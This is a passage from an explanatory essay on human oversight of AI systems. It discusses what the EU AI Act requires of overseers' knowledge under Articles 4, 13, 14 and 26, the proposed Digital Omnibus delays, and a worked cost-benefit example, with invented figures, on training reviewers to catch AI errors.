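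The fieldwork shows how the two kinds of knowledge work together, but it doesn't measure how much either contributes. Everyone it describes had some relevant expertise and was testing agents as part of the job. A biologist using an agent to finish a paper would have less time and less reason to look for shortcuts in the agent's work. Passi and Singh didn't compare scientists who knew the agents well with scientists who didn't, so the claim that all four components are necessary is supported by argument and a few well-chosen cases.

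### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Its strictest rules on oversight apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI that screens job applicants, marks students' work or helps judges research the law. These rules generally don't cover a lawyer who uses a chatbot to write a brief, or most post-editors.

The Act deals with overseers' knowledge mainly in three places:

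| Provision | Who has the duty | What it asks for, as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Companies that supply AI and organisations that use it | Measures to give staff a sufficient level of AI literacy, as far as possible |
| Article 14 | Mainly suppliers of high-risk systems | Systems that let overseers understand their capacities and limitations, notice problems, interpret the output and override or stop it |
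| Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

Article 14 comes closest to requiring failure-pattern knowledge. Gaube and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't remove. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limitations, which should involve knowing more than that AI makes mistakes, and to stay aware of automation bias. These duties apply only as far as appropriate and proportionate, so an overseer of a simple system may need less. For some uses of AI to identify people at a distance from their faces or other features, the article also requires two competent, trained people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

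Another provision, Article 13, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to provide some of this knowledge in instructions that state how accurate the system is and describe known circumstances that could make it dangerous. Overseers could learn from these instructions where the system fails, provided the supplier has tested for those failures and updates the instructions when the system changes.

Article 26 requires "competence" but doesn't define it. A hospital could reasonably take it to mean mastery of medicine, an understanding of the particular system, or both. Article 4 comes closest to requiring general AI literacy, although it also requires organisations to consider what their staff already know and where they will use the system. A general online course might be enough for an office worker who uses a chatbot to draft emails, but it would poorly prepare someone to oversee a system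 that ranks job applicants.

Article 4 began to apply on 2 February 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the duties for most high-risk systems were to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would move these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The amendments would also replace companies' duty under Article 4 with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. Organisations should therefore take their deadlines from the Act's current consolidated text, not the 2024 version.

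### Acting before the evidence is complete

The lawmakers who wrote these articles assumed that overseers need to understand the system as well as the subject. This is plausible, but experiments have tested only parts of it. Teaching people about AI has sometimes made them more suspicious without making them better at finding errors. Hardly any studies have taught specialists how a model tends to fail and then counted the errors they caught.

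There is still a good case for requiring some training now. People already oversee AI that affects patients and job applicants, and a lesson is often cheap compared with the harm it might prevent. Suppose 100 of the reports a reviewer reads each year contain a serious error. If a €200 lesson works, the reviewer catches five more of those errors, each of which would have cost €1,000. The lesson could therefore save €5,000, so it is worth buying if it has more than a 4% chance of working.

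If the lesson also makes the reviewer too suspicious, so that they reject another 1% of the 4,900 sound reports, and each unnecessary rejection costs €20, the extra cost is €980. The lesson then needs about a 24% chance of working to be worthwhile. All these numbers are invented, but the example shows why weak evidence can justify a cheap lesson and why it matters to measure how much correct work overseers reject.

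The stronger objection is that organisations may treat training as a substitute for effective oversight. An employer can show an inspector a certificate from a two-hour course much more easily than it can show that its reviewers catch errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and Passi and Singh describe overseers who take the blame for failures they had no real power to prevent. A certified reviewer who has only 15 seconds per case would be in that position.

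Requirements could also help produce the missing evidence. An employer that has to train 200 reviewers probably can't train them all in the same week, so it could start by teaching 100 of them, chosen at random, where the system fails. It could then compare how the two groups handle planted errors and correct outputs before it trains the rest.
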